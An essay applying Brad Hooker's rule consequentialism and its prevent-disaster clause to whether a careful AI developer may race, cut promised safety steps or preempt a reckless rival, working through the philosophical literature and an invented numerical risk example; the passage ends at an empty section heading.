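# Does a Rival's Recklessness Let an AI Developer Break Its Own Safety Rules? Rule Consequentialism and the Prevent-Disaster Clause

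## Rule consequentialism and its rule about preventing disaster

Rule consequentialism is the view that an act is wrong if it breaks the optimal code, the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the greatest expected value. Most of these rules are familiar: don't attack people, don't steal, keep your promises, don't lie. Brad Hooker, the philosopher whose defence of the theory helped to revive it around 2000, thinks the code also contains a prevent-disaster clause, a rule that overrides the others when breaking them is the only way to prevent a disaster.

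AI development is a hard case for that clause. Suppose a careful developer has publicly committed to certain safety steps. It tests each new model for dangerous capabilities, keeps safeguards around the model, and pauses if a test goes badly. A reckless rival is building the same kind of system and skips these steps. The careful developer believes that if the rival reaches a dangerous capability first, a great many people may die. It could race, speeding up its own work to get there before the rival while still carrying out every safety step it promised. It could cut safety steps, skipping or weakening the promised tests, safeguards or pauses. Or it could preempt, acting against the rival to slow or stop its project, either lawfully, for example by going to a regulator, or unlawfully, for example by sabotage.

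A developer that did one of these things might say that its rules apply in ordinary times but not when disaster looms. It would be claiming the rival exception, a permission for a developer to break its own safety rules because a competitor is reckless. Whether rule consequentialism supports any such permission depends on what kind of rule the prevent-disaster clause is and how a rule gets into the optimal code.

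### Two criteria of wrongness

Consequentialists assess things solely by how good their consequences are, but they disagree about which things to assess this way. Act consequentialists assess individual acts, and hold that an act is wrong if some available alternative would have better (expected) consequences. Rule consequentialists assess whole codes of rules, and the best code then determines which acts are wrong. In *Rule Consequentialism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised 2023), Hooker names George Berkeley as arguably the first rule consequentialist. Berkeley wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind guides the framing of the rule, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

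Act and rule consequentialists are closer in practice than these definitions suggest. Nearly all act consequentialists advise people to follow ordinary rules, such as those against lying and stealing, rather than work out the best act on every occasion, because following the rules will on the whole bring about better results. They treat this as advice about how to decide, not as an account of what makes an act wrong.

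An example from Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, shows how act and rule consequentialism can disagree about whether an act was right. Your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, but nobody saw you go. A lie would almost certainly succeed, and the truth will annoy her and strain your relationship. Neither answer would lead to disaster. Both theories advise a decision procedure that includes a rule against lying, so you tell the truth. But if lying had the higher expected value, an act consequentialist has to conclude that your honest answer was wrong, even though you followed the recommended procedure. Hooker finds this close to paradoxical, since calling an act wrong condemns it, and it is odd to condemn someone for doing what the right procedure recommended. For a rule consequentialist, the honest answer was right even if lying would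 have had a slightly better result.

So an act-consequentialist developer and a rule-consequentialist one might write identical safety policies and follow them identically for years. They would disagree when skipping a test looked slightly better than running it. If that calculation was correct, the act consequentialist would have to grant that skipping the test was right, but the rule consequentialist would not, unless the code allowed skipping it.

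How much this difference matters is disputed. Driver (2002), reviewing Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World*, argues that a sophisticated act consequentialist can treat rules as rules of thumb and so avoid most of the embarrassments that Hooker wants to avoid. She doubts that his theory does better at this, though she calls it the best version of rule consequentialism available. She thinks it appeals to people who believe that some things are wrong whatever the circumstances.

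### Hooker's formula, part by part

Driver quotes Hooker's full statement of the theory, which says that an act is wrong if and only if the best code forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value in terms of well-being, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere in each new generation internalised it. The costs of getting people to internalise a code count against it. If two or more codes tie for the greatest expected value, the one closest to conventional morality decides which acts are wrong.

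Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In Hooker's example, an act has a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of one worth −3, so its expected value is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. The arithmetic is the same for codes of rules, but the inputs are much less clear. The probabilities must be justified by the evidence available at the time, not just any estimates people happen to hold. Hooker concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that such calculations will often be impressionistic, but he thinks people can still make some informed judgements about which rules would do more good, as legislators claim to.

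The priority for the worst off changes how well-being adds up. Suppose 10,000 people have 1 unit of well-being each and 100,000 others have 10 each, for a total of 1,010,000. A different arrangement gives the first group 8 each and the second group 9 each, for a total of 980,000. The first arrangement is better on a plain sum, but if the well-being of the worse-off group counts five times over, the second is better, by 1,300,000 to 1,050,000. Five is only an illustration, and Hooker admits that it is hard to pick any multiplier without being arbitrary. In the AI case this part of the formula probably matters less than the others, since the kind of catastrophe the careful developer fears would fall on rich and poor alike.

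吉村 (2024), in *規則帰結主義を巡る論争*, a Japanese survey of the debate, explains Hooker's notion of internalising a rule as having a set of dispositions: to follow the rule, to disapprove when others break it, and to encourage them to keep it. People with these dispositions can still lapse, so some harm would remain even if everybody had internalised a ban on harming others. Hooker asks what would happen if people had these dispositions, whereas earlier rule consequentialists asked what would happen if people complied with the rule. His approach therefore also counts effects that don't come from acts of compliance. For example, people who know that their neighbours have internalised a ban on theft can stop worrying about their property, and that relief counts in the rule's favour even on days when nobody would have stolen anything.

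Hooker frames the test in terms of new generations so that it ignores how hard it is to talk people out of the morality they already have. If the test counted that difficulty, sexist rules would score better in a society already raised on them. He therefore imagines teaching each candidate code to children who have not yet learned any other. He wants the theory to yield the same code for Michigan in the 1960s as for Mississippi. By the same reasoning, neither the careful developer nor its rival can excuse its conduct by saying that its industry has a rougher culture than others.

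The theory assumes that some people will not accept the code. Hooker, like Richard Brandt before him, puts acceptance at about 90%. The code therefore needs rules for dealing with everyone else, who may well include the reckless rival. Some rule consequentialists now ask instead which code would be best to teach to everyone, and leave open how many people would come to accept it.

The tie-break affects any newly proposed exception. Hooker defends it because social change regularly has unexpected effects, these usually seem to be bad, and bigger departures from existing morality leave more room for them. A code with a new clause about competitors in a technological race would therefore have to do better than the familiar code, since a tie would favor the familiar one.

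A moral code for all of humanity would not mention testing AI models before release. If the careful developer is morally bound to take its safety steps, it is because of more general rules. The developer promised to take these steps, and the optimal code has a rule about promises. The steps also protect strangers from harm, which the code has rules about too.

### Internalisation costs

Internalisation costs are the costs of teaching a rule to a new generation and getting that generation to be moved by it. They can determine which code rule consequentialism favours. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Code A is fairly simple and undemanding, and its expected value once people have accepted it is n. Code B is more complicated and demanding, and its expected value once accepted is n + 5. Code B is therefore better if internalisation costs are ignored.

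Getting people to internalise a code uses up some of its benefit, 1 unit for Code A and 7 for Code B. That leaves A at n − 1 and B at n + 5 − 7, or n − 2. Code A comes out one unit ahead, although a society that already lived by Code B would be doing better. With these figures, B would come out ahead if internalising it used up less than 6 units. Hooker invented these numbers, and they illustrate only that a better set of rules can lose to a worse one because it is too hard to learn.

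A moral code becomes harder to teach as it grows longer and more complex, because each extra rule or qualification takes time and attention to learn and makes mistakes more likely. Children also start out caring mostly about themselves and a few people near them, so the larger the repeated sacrifices a rule requires for strangers, the harder it is to teach. At some point the burden of teaching a stricter code exceeds the good that the extra strictness would do.

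Each exception makes a code harder to teach, as any added qualification does. This difficulty is a large part of Hooker's reply to the collapse objection, the charge that rule consequentialism, by adding exceptions wherever they do good, ends up requiring the same acts as act consequentialism. It also means that a supporter of the rival exception has to show more than that breaking a safety rule would sometimes have turned out well. He has to show that a code containing the exception has better consequences than a code without it, counting both the difficulty of teaching the exception and its effects once people have learned it.

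### Why not calculate case by case?

The simplest code would have only one rule, to maximise the good. Hooker rejects it for the same four reasons that lead act consequentialists to recommend ordinary rules for everyday decisions.

The first is ignorance. Hooker points out that to calculate properly, a person would have to know which acts are open to her, what each might lead to, how good or bad each result would be, and how probable each one is. People often lack one of these and sometimes all four. The second is that even when the information exists, getting it can take more time and effort than the decision is worth. Hooker imagines choosing between two cheap bicycles for the ride to work. If he spends months researching the choice and loses forty-five minutes every working day by walking in the meantime, he loses far more than he could gain by picking the better bicycle.

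The third reason is bias. People make mistakes in calculating, especially in a hurry, and their mistakes tend to favour themselves. They underestimate both how much harm their profitable plans will do to others and how likely that harm is. The fourth reason builds on the third. Everybody knows that other people are biased in this way. If everybody also knew that others would lie, steal or break promises whenever their own calculations favoured it, nobody could rely on anybody. In a passage that Driver quotes, Hooker predicts the result of a one-rule code: "Trust would break down." People would put great effort into protecting themselves, and would hesitate to begin any joint project that depended on someone else keeping a promise later.

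Philosophers have disputed this last reason more than the others. D. H. Hodgson, John Hospers and John Harsanyi argued that trust would collapse among people who calculated the consequences of every act, but Peter Singer and David Lewis argued that it would not.

Of the four reasons, the one about cost has little force for the careful developer. It works for bicycles because the stakes are small, but when a developer thinks that millions of lives are in question, no plausible amount of research is too expensive. Ignorance is a bigger problem than in the bicycle case, because the developer has to estimate what is going on inside a competitor that has every reason to hide it. Bias is a bigger problem too, because deciding to drop its safety steps and press ahead would bring the developer customers and investors, and it would be deciding in a hurry. The reason about trust still applies, because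 promises about safety are worth something to regulators, the public and other developers only if they expect the developer to keep those promises even when it has second thoughts.

An act consequentialist who accepts the first three reasons should be just as suspicious as a rule consequentialist when a developer concludes that its rules do more harm than good this time. Rule consequentialism adds that even if the developer is correct, that alone does not make it right to break the rules.

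### Why the code has a prevent-disaster clause

Rule consequentialism can forbid an act even when the act would do more good. The obvious objection is that keeping a rule is sometimes catastrophic, and a person who keeps it anyway is guilty of rule worship. Suppose the only way to prevent a death, or someone's long-lasting misery, is to break a fairly minor promise. Or suppose, as in an old case that Driver mentions, that a murderer asks where his intended victim is. Someone who keeps the promise or answers the murderer honestly has misunderstood what promises and honesty are for. If rule consequentialism required this, most people would reasonably reject it.

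Hooker answers the charge of rule worship by arguing that the optimal code would include a rule to prevent disaster, which would take priority over the other rules when they conflict, because a code with such a rule would do more good than one without it. He writes that this rule "inoculates the theory" against the complaint. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he credits the answer to Brandt, whose papers of 1988 and 1989, reprinted in a 1992 collection, already included such a rule. *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* (Hooker, 2026), a handbook chapter in press, still discusses rule worship, along with collapse, incoherence and excessive idealisation.

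Like the rule against stealing, the prevent-disaster clause belongs in the code because of the good that would come of people's internalising it, minus the burden of teaching it. Hooker is firm that the clause is not a concession to act consequentialism. An overriding rule to maximise the good would have people lie or steal whenever doing so was even slightly better, whereas the prevent-disaster clause applies only where the difference in expected value is far larger. How much larger is a hard question, and the answer seems to vary with the rule that someone proposes to break. The code also contains a general rule about doing good for others, but that rule does not override the others. If it did, it would bring back all the problems of case-by-case calculation.

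Hooker holds that where the clause applies, people must prevent the disaster, up to a limit on how much they have to sacrifice over a whole life. Beyond that limit they may go on but don't have to. A developer that appeals to the clause because of a competitor's bad behaviour, to show that it *may* cut its safety steps, is therefore committed to a stronger claim. If the conditions really held and its sacrifice fell within the limit, it would have a duty to cut them, and a developer in the same position that kept its promises would be acting wrongly.

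The limit on sacrifice is also disputed. Driver gives the example of Molly, who could save hundreds of children from blindness by giving her entire fortune to charity. Doing so seems to count as preventing a disaster, yet on Hooker's account Molly can apparently keep her money, because a rule demanding so much would be too hard to teach. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness and arbitrary distinctions*, takes up the same worry and asks whether the clause can avoid being intolerably demanding without drawing a counterintuitive line around the duty to help. *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) disputes Hooker's reasoning about the largest disasters. It argues that the difficulty of teaching a demanding rule does not limit what the clause requires when humanity's survival is at stake, though its conclusion is mild, since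 removing lasting global harms also improves the odds of survival. If the argument is right, a developer facing a threat on that scale could not excuse itself by pointing to the sacrifice that prevention would require.

As Hooker states it, the clause applies regardless of where the danger comes from. In the case of the murderer at the door, another person's wrongdoing makes the lie permissible, so a rival's recklessness could also trigger the clause. But the person at the door can be nearly certain what the murderer will do, and her lie puts nobody else at risk. A developer that skips its own safety tests because of what it suspects about a competitor lacks that certainty and puts other people at risk.

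## What must be true before the disaster rule permits breaking another rule

Lying to the murderer at the door is an easy case for the prevent-disaster clause. A death is bad enough to justify a lie, nothing except a lie will send the murderer away, and the lie leads to a far better result than the truth would. These are separate conditions, and a case can meet two and still fail the third.

### The size of the disaster

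Hooker sets no fixed size above which a harm counts as a disaster. In *Ideal Code, Real World*, as quoted in Woodard's *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists* (2022), he says that a small disaster justifies breaking a small promise, but it takes a larger one to justify stealing and a much larger one to justify inflicting serious physical harm on innocent people. In a 2005 reply to critics, quoted by Woollard, he similarly says that a much smaller disaster justifies breaking a promise than justifies seriously injuring someone.

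Woollard explains why a single standard for what counts as a disaster would not work. If one death never counted, people would not be allowed to break a promise to save a life. If one death always counted, they would be allowed to cut off someone's legs to save somebody else. Teaching people either code is very unlikely to have the best results, and the clause was supposed to keep the theory from having such implications.

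Some promises also carry more weight than others. In another passage that Woodard quotes, Hooker says that people who have internalised the right rules would break a small promise to save someone from a huge loss, but would keep a solemn promise about an important matter if breaking it prevented only a small loss. A developer's public commitment to test its models is presumably closer to the solemn promise. Breaking it may also put strangers at risk, which would make the rules against harming people relevant. Hooker's scale covers inflicting serious harm but includes no figure for imposing a risk of it, so it is unclear how much larger the disaster would have to be to permit breaking the commitment.

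### No other way to prevent it

According to Hooker, the disaster rule outweighs the rule against lying "only where the only way to prevent disaster is to lie". Kahn (2013), in *Rule consequentialism and disasters*, similarly describes the disaster rule as covering breaches that are a "necessary means" of avoiding disaster. A breach is a necessary means only if it would prevent the disaster and no permissible act would.

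Suppose you have promised to go to a friend's birthday party, and on the way you find a man who has collapsed. The clause doesn't release you from your promise if you can call an ambulance and still get to the party, or if the man is already dead. People tend to remember that breaking the promise must be necessary to prevent the disaster and forget that it must also work, perhaps because in most examples it obviously will.

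The disaster clause permits breaking another rule only if doing so would prevent the disaster, however large the disaster is. In *From Brad to worse*, Mulgan imagines a world in which human extinction is imminent and unavoidable. No disaster could be much larger, but the clause would not permit anyone in that world to break a promise, because doing so would not prevent the extinction.

In Hooker's example of the employee who left work early, the employee cannot see that a lie is needed to prevent a disaster, so she tells the truth. This suggests that a rule stands unless the person has grounds for thinking that breaking it is necessary. The same applies to a developer that would like to break a safety rule, which would have to consider what it could do about its rival without breaking the rule.

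### A very much larger difference

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hooker says that the clause applies only when there is a "very much larger difference" in expected value between keeping the rule and breaking it. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster if the agent keeps the rule, *q* the probability if she breaks it, *D* how bad the disaster would be, and *C* the other losses from the breach. Then the expected gain from the breach is (*p* − *q*) × *D* − *C*.

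A larger threat doesn't always give a stronger reason to break a rule, because breaking the rule may prevent less harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flood has a 50% chance of killing 1,000 people, and that breaking a promise would lower the chance to 49%. Breaking it would save 10 lives in expectation. Now suppose the chance is only 2%, but breaking the promise would eliminate it. That would save 20 lives in expectation. The second flood therefore gives a stronger reason to break the promise, even though the first is far more dangerous.

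A modest gain in overall good isn't enough to justify breaking a rule. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, an essay defending the theory, holds that murder, torture and promise-breaking can be wrong even when they do somewhat more good than the alternatives. Hooker's 2020 chapter allows an exception in extremely rare cases where breaking a rule would prevent a disaster and keeping it would not, even though the overall difference between the two acts is slight. He thinks the overriding commitment to prevent disasters would require the breach in those cases. Presumably, the breach in such cases does nearly as much harm as it prevents.

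Hooker's wording in the Encyclopedia leaves no room for this exception. The difference matters when breaking a rule would avert one danger but create another almost as great. The clause would seem to require the breach under the 2020 wording but would not apply under the Encyclopedia's. The Encyclopedia's wording fits better with Hooker's argument against deciding each act by calculating its consequences. If the new danger would itself be a disaster, a rule to prevent disasters gives reasons both for and against the breach.

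### Kahn's definition

According to Kahn's definition, which Woollard quotes, a situation is a disaster if and only if allowing everyone to break one or more rules of the ideal code to prevent it, when there is no other way, has greater net value (benefits minus costs) than not allowing it.

If everybody were permitted to break a minor promise when that was the only way to save a life, some people would be let down and promises would be a little less reliable, but many lives would be saved. The permission would do more good than harm, so by the definition a threatened death is a disaster relative to minor promises. If everybody were permitted to break a minor promise to spare a stranger some small annoyance, the loss of reliability would plausibly outweigh the gain, so the annoyance is not a disaster.

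Kahn's question is therefore about a permission that everyone has, so one breach that would turn out well doesn't settle it. Before breaking its safety rules because a rival is reckless, a careful developer would have to ask what would happen if every developer in that position were allowed to do the same, including developers that are less careful than they think.

He used the definition to answer the objection that rule consequentialists have no principled way to tell disasters from other bad outcomes. Unlike Hooker, he held that "disaster" is not vague when rule consequentialists use it this way. He also argued that even if it were vague, this would be no reason to prefer another theory, because every plausible ethical theory needs something like a disaster clause.

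### The tortured Londoners

Woollard agrees with Kahn that the code itself has to determine what counts as a disaster, but she objects that he seems to assume one standard for all rules and that his version of the theory leaves out internalisation costs. On her account, a situation is a disaster relative to a particular prohibition in a particular context if and only if the optimal code would permit breaking that prohibition in that context to avoid the situation.

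In Woollard's sense, calling an outcome a disaster already means that the code permits breaking a rule to avoid it, so nobody can first establish that something is a disaster and then infer that they may break the rule. Human extinction is a disaster in the ordinary sense, but a developer still has to show that the code would permit breaking this safety commitment in these circumstances to avoid it.

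Kahn's own example brings out both disagreements. A demon has 8,000,000 Londoners in its power and will spare them a year of torture only if John tells Harriet a lie. Clearly John should lie. He should still lie if there is one victim fewer, to save 7,999,999 people. Kahn thinks that if we keep removing victims one at a time, the number will eventually be too low to count as a disaster. It would then be only a "near disaster". Richard Arneson has asked why that should make such a difference, and his question leads to the collapse objection.

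Woollard replies that in this example the number of victims never gets too low to justify the lie. Unless the lie is unusual in some way, one Londoner being tortured for a year is bad enough. Kahn could repair the example by having John cut off Harriet's finger instead. Then one tortured Londoner may not be enough to justify the act, eight million surely are, and there is a real question about how many it takes.

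Woollard thinks there is probably no exact line, because of how people learn rules. It would be hard to memorise a precise number for every combination of rule, sacrifice and context, and harder still to feel that there is a huge moral difference between saving *n* people and saving *n* − 1. One more victim matters morally, but it matters just as much at every other number, where it doesn't change the verdict. She compares an exact line to a code that treated pain as more important on Tuesdays. People would want to know what was special about Tuesdays, and "the code says so" would not satisfy them.

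Kahn can answer this, since he holds that a distinction isn't arbitrary if the ideal code draws it. Woollard responds that it would still seem arbitrary to the people learning it, and so would be hard to teach. She is not entirely sure that a rule consequentialist may argue this way, because moral judgements are supposed to come out of the theory and so shouldn't be used to work out which code is best. She suggests appealing to a lack of coherence in the code instead.

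Woollard allows a rule consequentialist to use a precise boundary when there are good reasons for one. The speed limit on the M3 motorway is 70 miles per hour, and although driving at 71 is little different, a clear limit helps drivers avoid driving dangerously and makes penalties fairer. The demon's bargain is different, because there aren't many people who regularly face it and are tempted to lie too easily. AI developers under competitive pressure seem more like the motorists, because their decisions recur, they can gain from reading the rule generously, and outsiders need to be able to tell whether they have broken it.

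Where no line exists, some acts are neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden. Woollard doesn't conclude that these acts are permitted by default, because Hooker's code also includes dispositions to blame and to feel guilt. In a hard case, it may be inappropriate to blame the person who broke the rule, but the code may still require her to feel a kind of moral regret.

### What the clause adds to the other rules

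Woodard considers a series of cases in which you have promised to celebrate a friend's birthday and can prevent some harm only by missing it. The harm is tiny in the first case and grows from case to case until it is a disaster. You ought to keep the promise at the start and break it at the end, but Woodard thinks you have the same two reasons throughout, one to keep the promise and one to prevent the harm. If the prevent-disaster clause supplied a new reason at the threshold, we would have to explain two changes at the same point, the new kind of reason and the switch in verdict. It is simpler to say that the reason to prevent harm gets stronger until it outweighs the reason to keep the promise.

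Woodard concludes that the clause works differently from a rule like "keep your promises", which gives people a reason to act. People already have a reason to prevent harm, and the clause specifies when that reason overrides the others. In the Encyclopedia, Hooker remarks that even if Woodard is correct, the clause can still be accused of vagueness, since the line between cases where the reason overrides the others and cases where it doesn't may be indeterminate.

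If Woodard is right, a rival's recklessness doesn't give the careful developer any new kind of reason. The developer always had a reason to prevent harm and a reason to keep its commitments. The rival may make the harm larger or more likely, which may strengthen the first reason, but the second remains. Woodard also considers whether the reason to prevent harm is part of a broader reason to promote the good. On that view the benefits of the careful developer's own technology would also count, but he adds that such a reason may not typically outweigh others unless there is a disaster to prevent. A developer could not break its rules simply because it expected to do more good by winning.

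A developer might instead say that moral rules for ordinary life were never meant for a race to build dangerous machines, and that it has to step outside them. Woollard calls a provision that allows this an escape clause, and distinguishes it from Hooker's disaster clause. An escape clause would permit or require acts outside the code when they are necessary to prevent a disaster that the code overlooks. For example, if people could not be brought to care about those who will live in the far future, trying to teach them might be so burdensome that the optimal code would leave the far future out.

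The disaster clause is part of the code, so the code determines what counts as a disaster. An escape clause is for cases where the code gives the wrong answer, so it needs a standard outside the code. Woollard finds the idea of an escape clause interesting but doesn't settle whether rule consequentialists should adopt one. A developer would be making a riskier argument by invoking an escape clause, because Hooker's theory makes the code the test of wrongness, and the developer would also have to justify using another standard.

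### Permission, requirement and the limit on sacrifice

Hooker's clause normally both permits people to break a rule to prevent a disaster and requires them to do so. But when prevention would also demand a large sacrifice from the agent, it can be permitted without being required. Woollard imagines that John can save one Londoner from a year of torture only by lying to Harriet and also undergoing three months of torture himself. John may well be permitted to do this without being obliged to. The Londoner's torture is then a disaster relative to the rule against lying, but not relative to a requirement that John endure three months of torture. It may also be bad enough to make the sacrifice a reasonable choice for John, but that is a separate claim.

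Hooker limits what the clause can require by adding up a person's sacrifices over time. If each new sacrifice were judged separately, it would nearly always seem small compared with the good it would do, since there is always another life to save. In his 2020 chapter, the required total is "significant" but no more than that. He accepts this vagueness because a more specific limit would be too inflexible.

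Robert Noggle objects to any cap of this kind. In his example, which Woollard takes up, Alice has already given as much as the cap requires, and then sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Saving the child would only muddy her clothes, yet the cap seems to let her walk past. Peter Unger's case of Bob also counts against such a cap. Bob has put nearly all his savings into a rare Bugatti, and he can save a child from a runaway trolley only by diverting it into the car. Most people think he must do so, though they don't think everyone must give their life savings to famine relief.

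Woollard concludes that how much a person must give up depends on the kind of sacrifice, her relationship to the victim, and how the sacrifice is connected to the rescue. Someone personally involved in an emergency, for instance because she is nearby and the only one who can help, may have to give up a great deal, even if she has already given a lot to charity. *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness* (2025) examines whether the devices that Hooker and Mulgan use keep their theories from demanding too much, and argues that showing less partiality towards the present generation may not be a drawback.

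Hooker makes an exception to his limit on self-sacrifice when extreme sacrifice is the only way to secure a good on the scale of saving "a significant proportion of humanity". Patrick Kaczmarek goes further in *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up*, which rejects the limit where the risk is extinction. He supposes that at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives of normal length could still be lived, so lowering the probability of extinction by 0.00001 adds at least 100 billion lives in expectation. He grants that a rule requiring such calculations would be too complicated for individuals to internalise, and assigns the calculations to institutions. Individuals need only learn a general rule to minimise existential risk.

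Kaczmarek's argument and Hooker's exception are both about how much an agent must give up to prevent a catastrophe. They don't show that an agent may impose more on other people, so Kaczmarek's argument doesn't give an AI developer the very wide licence it might expect as an institution. A developer might have to give up its profits or its lead to save a large part of humanity, and it could do that without breaking any safety rule.

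If Kaczmarek's numbers are right and a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction is worth 100 billion lives, almost any breach that reduces that probability will pass the test of size and the test of a very much larger difference. It would still be uncertain whether the breach would reduce the probability, and whether something permissible would do so instead. Even the direction of the effect can be uncertain. Hilary Greaves raised with Kaczmarek the worry that faster development might bring dangerous technologies sooner. He replied that such risks depend mainly on how the transition goes, not on how long it lasts, and that a society without persistent global harms such as hunger would be better prepared for it. He borrows Nick Bostrom's comparison with a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the risk. He also admits that people are "problematically clueless" about how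 particular interventions will shape the far future.

### Does the rival's conduct trigger the clause?

The prevent-disaster clause can be read in two ways when the danger comes from somebody else. On the conduct reading, a careful developer may set its own rules aside once a rival abandons the rules and recklessly brings a disaster closer. On the own-breach reading, the developer may do so only if its breach would avert the disaster and no permissible action would. The rival's behaviour then matters only because it affects whether those conditions are met.

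A rival's recklessness doesn't by itself permit a developer to break its own rules, although the conduct reading has some support in Hooker's wording. He writes that the disaster rule "springs into operation when disasters threaten", and a reckless rival is certainly a threat. Woollard's definition makes disaster relative to a context, which could include what competitors are doing. But Hooker adds that the rule operates even when an agent can prevent the disaster only by breaking some other rule. The threat gives the agent a duty to prevent the disaster, and she may break the other rule because she cannot prevent the disaster without doing so. Woollard's definition also depends on whether the code would permit the breach in order to avoid the outcome, so the breach must still prevent the disaster even if the context includes the rival.

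The conduct reading gives the wrong answer in two versions of Kahn's demon example, which is a good test because the demon is a worse wrongdoer than any reckless company. Suppose first that the demon will torture all 8,000,000 Londoners whatever John says. The demon is just as wicked as before and the disaster is just as large, but John has no reason to lie to Harriet. Now suppose that the lie would save one Londoner. John may lie because it would spare that person. If sparing that person also meant that Harriet would lose a finger, he would have to weigh her finger against one victim, not eight million.

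The old case of the sheriff, who can prevent a riot only by having an innocent person punished, supports the same conclusion. Lawlor (2004), in *Hooker's ideal code and the sacrifice problem*, notes that Hooker's theory seems at first able to avoid saying that the sheriff should do it. On the conduct reading, the sheriff could cite the rioters' violence, although the person he punishes has done nothing. On the own-breach reading, he would have to show that punishing this person would stop the riot, that nothing else would, and that the riot would be disastrous enough to justify seriously harming an innocent. If the riot were deadly enough, the clause might still permit the punishment, which many people will find hard to accept, but the rioters' violence alone would not be sufficient.

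The optimal code has other rules for dealing with people who reject it. In the Encyclopedia, Hooker says it must include rules about punishment, partly to deter wrongdoers and partly to get dangerous people off the streets. These rules cover what others may do to the wrongdoer, but they don't release others from their duties to third parties.

Hooker's 2020 chapter also discusses an objection closer to the developer's complaint. David Lyons argued that it is unfair to require someone to follow a burdensome rule when others are ignoring it. Suppose a rule requires everybody to restrict their behaviour to protect the environment, and nobody else does. Following it alone would be a burden and would achieve nothing. Douglas Portmore has argued more recently that a person in this position has no sufficient reason to comply. Derek Parfit replied that the best rules would include one against making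 sacrifices that "would do no good whatever".

Parfit's rule, like the disaster clause, depends on the effects of the agent's own act. Other people's non-compliance matters under this rule because it can make compliance useless. A developer could appeal to the rule, instead of the disaster clause, to justify the rival exception, arguing that care is pointless if its competitor is going to cause a catastrophe anyway. But the developer's safety tests still protect people from its own models, whatever the competitor does.

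The own-breach reading therefore fits the texts much better. Oddly, on this reading a more reckless rival can leave the careful developer with a weaker case for breaking its rules. Recklessness raises *p*, the probability of disaster if the developer keeps its rules. But a rival that will build and release its system whatever anyone else does may raise *q*, the probability of disaster if the developer breaks them, just as much, and then breaking the rules gains nothing.

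## Racing, cutting safety steps and preempting, each judged by the disaster rule

On the own-breach reading, the careful developer may break a rule only if doing so would make a disaster much less likely and no permissible act would reduce the risk as much. Racing, cutting safety steps and preempting the rival break different rules and affect the risk of disaster differently, so each needs its own verdict.

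Nobody seems to have published an application of Hooker's clause to AI developers, so the verdicts here come from applying the theory to an invented case. The closest published argument is *Principles for the AGI Race* by William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's alignment teams. It proposes rules for companies trying to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things a human can do). Saunders considers his method closer to rule consequentialism than to act consequentialism because he asks which rules would be good for anyone in a similar position to adopt, including people who are misinformed or biased. A commenter replied that act consequentialism with enough humility would lead to the same principles.

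### The example in numbers

Suppose the careful developer and the reckless rival are the only companies that can reach the dangerous capability, and only the first system to reach it can cause a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is 5% if the careful developer gets there first with its safety steps in place, 10% if it gets there first after cutting them, and 20% if the rival gets there first. With its safety steps in place, the careful developer has a 40% chance of being first.

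The total risk is then 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 2% + 12% = 14%. Two of those fourteen points come from the careful developer's own system and twelve from the rival's. The same sum for other choices gives these results:

| Choice | Chance of being first | Risk from own system | Risk from rival's system | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the safety steps | 40% | 2% | 12% | 14% |
| Stop building | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
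| Race | 55% | 3.3% | 9% | 12.3% |
| Race, and the rival speeds up too | 40% | 2.4% | 15% | 17.4% |
| Cut steps, small gain in speed | 50% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Cut steps, larger gain | 60% | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| Cut steps, largest gain | 70% | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| Cut steps, and the rival cuts more | 60% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

In the racing rows, haste raises the careful developer's own risk from 5% to 6%. In the two rows where the rival responds, the rival's risk rises from 20% to 25%. These figures are assumptions, because nobody knows the real ones, and they are useful only for seeing what the verdicts depend on.

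### Racing

It isn't obvious that racing breaks any rule, since a developer that races still carries out every safety step it promised. Saunders uses the word more broadly, for any case where a company does something that would be bad for other people and justifies it by saying that the world is better off if it wins than if somebody else does. Cutting safety steps would often count as racing in his sense.

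Still, a faster schedule can endanger people. Staff have less time to study each test result and to learn from one model before they train the next. The optimal code surely has some rule against exposing strangers to serious danger, and adding a percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe might break it. But then the careful developer would also break that rule at its ordinary speed, because its system is already 5% likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives first. Saunders thinks a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high for the first atomic bomb test, which some of the scientists had feared would ignite the atmosphere. The careful developer's 5% is fifty times that, so the developer may need the disaster clause, or something like it, to justify building at all.

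Suppose for now that the developer is allowed to build. If the rival carries on as before, racing lowers the total risk from 14% to 12.3%, because it removes three points of risk from the rival's system and adds 1.3 from the developer's own. If the rival speeds up in response, the total rises to 17.4%. Racing therefore leaves the expected risk unchanged if the rival has a one-third chance of responding, since 12.3 + 5.1/3 = 14, and increases it if the chance is higher. A company, especially a reckless one, seems more than one-third likely to respond when it learns that a competitor is trying to overtake it. That is a guess, but the careful developer would have to guess too.

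Even if the clause permitted racing, it would do so only while racing was necessary. Saunders wants any company that races to write down in advance when it would stop, for example if it gained a comfortable lead, or if its rival changed in a way that made the rival's winning less bad. He mentions the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. He also quotes Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt that a bomb was possible, as saying that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail.

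The disaster clause therefore gives racing only weak support. A developer that speeds up without noticeably endangering anyone probably doesn't need the clause. One that does endanger people would have to show that its rival is unlikely to respond, and that it couldn't reduce the danger as much in some other way.

### Cutting safety steps

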